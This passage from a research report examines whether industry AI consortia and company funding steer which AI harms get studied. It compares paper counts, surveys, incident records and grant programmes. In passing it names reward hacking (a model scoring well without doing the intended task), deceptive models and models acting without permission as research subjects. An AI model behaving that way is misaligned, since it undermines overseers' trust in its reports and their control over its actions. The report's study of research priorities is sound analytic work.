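| Fake images, sound and video | Guidance | – | In scope | – | Excluded | – |
| False statements by chatbots | In scope | – | – | Partly | Excluded | – |
| Job losses and poor working conditions | Guidance | – | – | – | – | – |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | In scope | – | – | Guidance | Excluded | Guidance, funded |
| Advice on suicide and self-harm | In scope | – | – | Guidance | Excluded | Guidance |
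| Emotional dependence on chatbots | In scope | – | – | – | – | – |
| Concentration of corporate power | In scope | – | – | – | – | – |

Four of the six columns include work on cyberattacks, four include work on models that act without permission, and three include work on weapons. Two of those columns are the Forum and the fund it now runs, so the agreement is narrower than it looks. No column has a main output on emotional dependence or corporate power.

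Among these bodies, only the Partnership on AI has completed work on discrimination, fake media or jobs. It is also the only one that gives civil society groups half its board seats, and foundations paid for part of its work on jobs. This fits the idea that members and donors shape an agenda. But in the table, a single guide counts as much as a series of reports, and the Partnership no longer has a programme devoted to fairness.

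A row of dashes may also mean that hardly anyone studies the harm. Checking this requires knowing what researchers outside the consortia have been working on.

### Safety research at companies and universities

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). Using a language model to read titles and abstracts, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They divided credit for joint papers, so a company that employed half the authors got half the credit.

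Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16 per cent compared with 12 per cent), but they concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Most of this work concerns models before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias.

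They also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to harms and sensitive uses after release. Such words appeared in about 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. The rates below are the count for each subject divided by each group's total.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
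| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| False answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The overall gap comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to false answers, which customers notice and complain about. Both groups published very little on how models influence people's behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

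Universities also neglected emotional dependence, which makes it harder to blame the consortia's neglect of it on company interests alone. However, Strauss and colleagues argue that companies are partly responsible for the universities' neglect too. An academic who wants to know whether heavy users become isolated needs records of real conversations, which companies seldom share.

Keyword searches are crude. They would miss a paper on "emotional reliance" but count a technical paper on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the intended task, as research on behaviour. They also miss research that the five companies never publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest requiring ethics approval and registration before a study starts, which would reveal how much company research stays unpublished.

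The companies' choices matter more than the number of their papers suggests, because their papers are cited more often. They averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

### What ethics and safety researchers put first

A comparison based on five companies and six universities leaves out most of the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a broader sample, comparing 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The two research communities often disagree about which risks deserve attention. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject, starting in 2018. The safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 organisations, including AI companies, universities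 and non-profits, as well as individual researchers.

One of the two researchers read each title and abstract and assigned up to three risks. The ethics papers focused mainly on discrimination, toxic content and exclusion, and the most frequent specific concern was biased automated decisions. Malicious use received only brief coverage, mostly since 2024.

The safety papers most often dealt with flaws in how developers design or evaluate a system, such as a model that works well only on its training data. Another major concern was the difficulty of understanding and monitoring what a model is doing. Some papers covered weapons and cyberattacks, but these were not the main subject.

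Neither community shares the top priority of the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund. The consortia selected the part of the safety researchers' agenda that concerns attackers, which is also the part governments ask about most. Their work on testing and on deceptive models also overlaps with that agenda.

The samples exaggerate some of these differences. One of the ethics conferences has "fairness" in its name, so it is unsurprising that discrimination ranked near the top. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out safety papers about a single field of application, which may have removed some work on biology or hacking. Even so, they found several of the same concerns in both literatures, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and models that nobody can explain. Safety papers have also come to resemble ethics papers more closely, at least in wording.

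The consortia have less excuse for neglecting the concerns that both communities share. Work on how to test models properly would serve both, and MLCommons and the Forum each do some of this. Other risks appear almost only in ethics papers, including software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. All three concern how organisations use AI on people who did not choose it, and who are neither the consortia's members nor those members' customers.

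### Whether company money changes the subject

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of the topics companies and universities study. It covers about 680,000 papers from companies with AI patents and 5.3 million from 100 leading US universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5 per cent of the companies that published on AI published anything on its ethical, social or legal effects.

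Companies that did publish on these effects covered fewer topics than academics and wrote less often about moral questions, environmental damage and ethical consequences. Ahmed and colleagues also examined 32 million citations in patents and found that company patents rarely cited this research. This is only weak evidence that the research had little influence on products, because a company can fix a biased model without patenting the fix.

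Some leading companies don't fit the pattern, having published as much in this area as elite universities. The sample ends in 2022 and includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably misses much of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their own websites.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,000 papers from three machine learning conferences for terms about social impact. They found no significant difference between company and academic papers. These conferences are mainly technical, and academics who write about society often publish elsewhere, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results above. Both results can be true if company and university engineers write about similar things, while universities also employ lawyers, philosophers and sociologists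 who study AI.

The difference in topics may come from whom companies hire rather than from pressure on their employees. For example, a researcher who cares about AI's environmental harms may prefer to work at a university. Separating the two explanations would require following the same researchers as they join or leave companies, or gain or lose company grants. Ahmed and colleagues compare groups of papers, so they cannot do this.

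Grants reach many researchers who do not work for companies. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies helped fund about 10 per cent of the papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51 per cent. The companies' share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues broke these figures down by technical field, such as language or computer vision, but not by the harms studied.

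These acknowledgements give only a lower limit on how much research companies funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the CVs of academic journal editors in social media research with public records, and found that the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors. A study that relies on public records will therefore count many funded researchers as "independent". This usually makes funded and independent researchers look more alike than they are, so funding could affect the choice of topics more than such studies find.

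Outside research on misinformation and platform dynamics, however, company ties in that field were close to average, including in work on mental health. If companies had steered researchers away from every embarrassing subject, ties would probably be less common in mental health research, where the platforms face some of their most damaging accusations.

### What researchers say

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why a field concerned with harm to people so rarely studies people. These interviews come closest to this report's question, but they are mainly about research methods.

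Several interviewees distrusted company research. A manager at a non-profit said much of the evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look robust. The only interviewee from industry also worried about the influence of commercial actors. Others wanted more cooperation with companies, because they have talented staff and large amounts of data on how people use their products.

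In the survey, researchers rated barriers to studying people on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but harm to their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI and lost the grant for it. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, a funder could pay for at least 300 computational papers with the money for one such experiment, so even a funder with no commercial interests would be tempted to favour harms that a benchmark can measure.

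High costs can explain why poorly funded academics avoid such studies, but they are a weaker excuse for the consortia, because the Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A trial of how a companion chatbot affects lonely adults would need a different design, but there is no obvious reason it would have to cost more.

Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, and people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in studying humans. The interviewees can describe how they experience industry's influence, but their accounts can't establish how often it changes what researchers study. The gap also shows signs of closing. Bo and colleagues cite several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 on emotional reliance and on chatbots that flatter their users, and acknowledge that companies have very recently begun to publish more on how people use their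 products.

### Recorded incidents and a misleading ratio

Another way to judge a consortium's agenda is to compare it with recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI helped to create, recorded 51 per cent more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to the consultancy BCG. Part of the increase may reflect wider use of AI or more attention from journalists, rather than less safe products.

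One simple way to measure a consortium's priorities is to divide a harm's share of the consortium's outputs by its share of recorded incidents. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a higher ratio means the harm makes up a larger share of outputs than of incidents. The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs by September 2026, of which five (27.8 per cent) were about biology. The table shows the ratio for four hypothetical counts of biological incidents in a database of 1,000.

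| Biological incidents | Share of incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 28 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 139 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 278 |
| 0 | 0% | Undefined |

All these results suggest that the Forum's choices differ greatly from the incident record, but a single extra news report could halve the ratio from 278 to 139. For discrimination, the ratio is zero whether the harm accounts for 1 per cent of incidents or 40 per cent, because none of the 18 briefs has discrimination in its title.

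The ratio is most misleading for rare catastrophes. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a good deal of research. But there would be a 99 per cent chance of no attack in ten years, which would leave the database with no such incidents to divide by. Nobody knows the real probability, so the Forum's priorities may still be wrong, but an empty incident record would not prove it.

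Some common harms are nearly as invisible. If hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, she will probably never find out, and no journalist will write about her. The database draws mostly on news reports, so it over-represents harms that are sudden, strange or easy to photograph, such as a chatbot insulting a celebrity, which may be widely reported the same day. It also counts incidents rather than victims, so a single embarrassing reply may get one entry, the same as a benefits system that wrongly cut off thousands of families.

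Incident records don't show a product's risks until someone builds it, so in 2021 they would have given the consortia little reason to study companion chatbots. The ratio can also make successful prevention look excessive, because if the Forum's work on biology prevented an attack, there would be fewer incidents to justify that work.

The measure works better for comparing harms that reach the press in similar ways. For example, one could compare how much attention a consortium gave to chatbots that encourage suicide and to chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. Following one harm over time can also be useful. If reports about a harm tripled over two years and a consortium produced nothing on it, the consortium should have to explain why.

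### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Research agendas differ when companies do not control the money. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which operated from 2017 to 2022, supported the MIT group that objected to the Partnership's draft on bail. The fund raised $26 million, according to a 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million. Most of the money came from fortunes made in technology, but no AI developer was a donor.

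The fund awarded about $23 million to 39 organisations for 42 projects. Of that, $14.5 million went to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which ran the fund together. The academic work covered misinformation, privacy, accountability, human rights, criminal justice, health and armed conflict. Smaller grants went to news organisations, makers of fact-checking tools and four advocacy groups. In total, the fund awarded two and a half times as much as the AI Safety Fund had by the end of 2025.

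| | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Years of grants | 2017–2022 | 2024–2025 |
| Money awarded | About $23 million | About $9.2 million |
| Donors | Foundations and a technology investor | Four AI companies, foundations and individuals |
| Main subjects | Misinformation, rights, criminal justice and governance | Biology, hacking and deceptive models |
| Campaigns for new laws | Yes | None known |

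About a quarter of the grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Amazon added a test for bias to one of its cloud products and publicly credited Oxford research that the fund had supported. Massachusetts legislators changed a bill on pretrial risk assessment in line with advice from the two universities. The ACLU's Massachusetts branch used its grant to hire a policy lawyer and contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance.

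The Partnership on AI examined the same two technologies in 2019 and 2020, and some of the same organisations were involved. The MIT Media Lab, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now belonged to the Partnership and also received money from the fund. The ACLU was a member, and its Massachusetts branch received a grant. The branch could use the fund's money to campaign for a ban without the consent of a company that sold facial recognition, whereas the ACLU's membership in the Partnership produced no position on a ban. This is good evidence that the Partnership was silent because it needed its members to agree, not because it lacked knowledge.

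The record is less impressive in other respects. The foundation that managed the fund's money hired Etulain and colleagues, who relied heavily on grantees' own accounts. Seven grantees reported no effect beyond their publications or products. In a random sample of 45 academic works, 31 per cent had five citations or fewer. The ACLU campaign coincided with a national movement against police surveillance, so some of the towns might have passed bans anyway.

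The fund was independent of companies, but its selection of grantees was not especially open. It found 29 of its recipients through the networks of its director and the two universities, and held only one open competition, worth $750,000. Only 15 per cent of grantees were outside the United States. Biological weapons and cyberattacks do not appear among the main academic subjects. The omission is understandable because the fund did most of its work before ChatGPT was released, but it shows that donors without AI products to protect can also overlook harms.

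Etulain and colleagues also faced a problem common to any attempt to measure influence on companies. Some grantees could not describe what a company had changed because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared damaging a relationship. The Partnership's director may have faced the same constraint when she declined to name companies that its work on fairness had influenced.

### Whether the consortia led or followed

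The dates suggest that the consortia mostly took up concerns that others had already raised. Journalists had exposed racial disparities in criminal risk scores three years before the Partnership's bail report, and the California bill gave the Partnership's staff a deadline. The founders announced the Frontier Model Forum eight months after ChatGPT came out, when governments were already asking about dangerous capabilities. METR had introduced the idea behind the members' safety frameworks before the Forum had any staff.

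Philanthropy and ideas also came before the consortia. Strauss and colleagues trace much of today's work on alignment and testing to philosophers and researchers who worried about human extinction, and whose ideas spread through companies and university centres. A researcher who believes that AI could end civilisation has a sincere reason to study that risk before biased hiring, and companies can hire and promote such people without having to change their minds. Strauss and colleagues treat commercial incentives and these beliefs as joint causes, but their data don't show which matters more.

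The consortia also had too little money to redirect a whole field. The UK's Alignment Project alone has about four times as much funding as the AI Safety Fund had awarded by the end of 2025.

The evidence that individual companies influenced research is much stronger than the evidence that consortia did. Hagendorff and Meding found that academic papers took up fashionable technical topics about two years later than company papers. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) found that 87 of 100 papers they examined from a leading 2022 conference on language technology used at least one pre-trained model, nearly always one from industry. Researchers who depend on a company's model tend to ask questions they can answer with it, whether or not the company belongs to a consortium.

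The consortia's influence is easiest to trace in definitions and tests. The AI Safety Fund helped fund the virology test whose results Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported. The AI Alliance reuses MLCommons' list of hazards, and the scope of a new US standards project closely matches the Forum's. In each case the consortium influenced how others measure a subject it did not discover, and which neighbouring subjects they leave out.

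Each type of evidence answers a different part of the question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statements and publications | What a consortium chose to do | What its members proposed and rejected |
| Counts of papers | Which subjects companies and universities publish on | Unpublished work, or why people chose a subject |
| Surveys and interviews | How researchers explain their choices | Influences they do not notice or will not admit |
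| Incident records | Harms that reached the press | How common a harm is, or what may happen next |
| Internal emails and minutes | Who asked for a change, and why | Whether the same thing happens elsewhere |

These kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. Incident records can make the attention to biological weapons look excessive, while estimates of the damage an attack could do make it look sensible. Neither is enough to determine whether the attention was justified, because the records count only past events and the estimates multiply an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. On emotional dependence, the consortia's publications suggest that companies avoided an awkward subject, but the paper counts show that universities hardly studied it either. Companies' control of conversation records could have held back research in both the consortia and universities, but so could high costs and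 late recognition of the harm.

Aitken and colleagues argue that it is extremely hard to tell capture from useful cooperation without proof of intent or evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The AI Safety Fund may offer a rough version of that evidence, because it kept its donors when the Forum took over its administration from the Meridian Institute in 2025. If the Forum spends the remaining money on a mix of subjects similar to Meridian's, the change of administrator probably made little difference. If grants for research on deceptive models stop while those for biology and hacking continue, the Forum's members may well have influenced the choice. This comparison would require the Forum to publish the subjects of the ten first-round grants it has not yet described.
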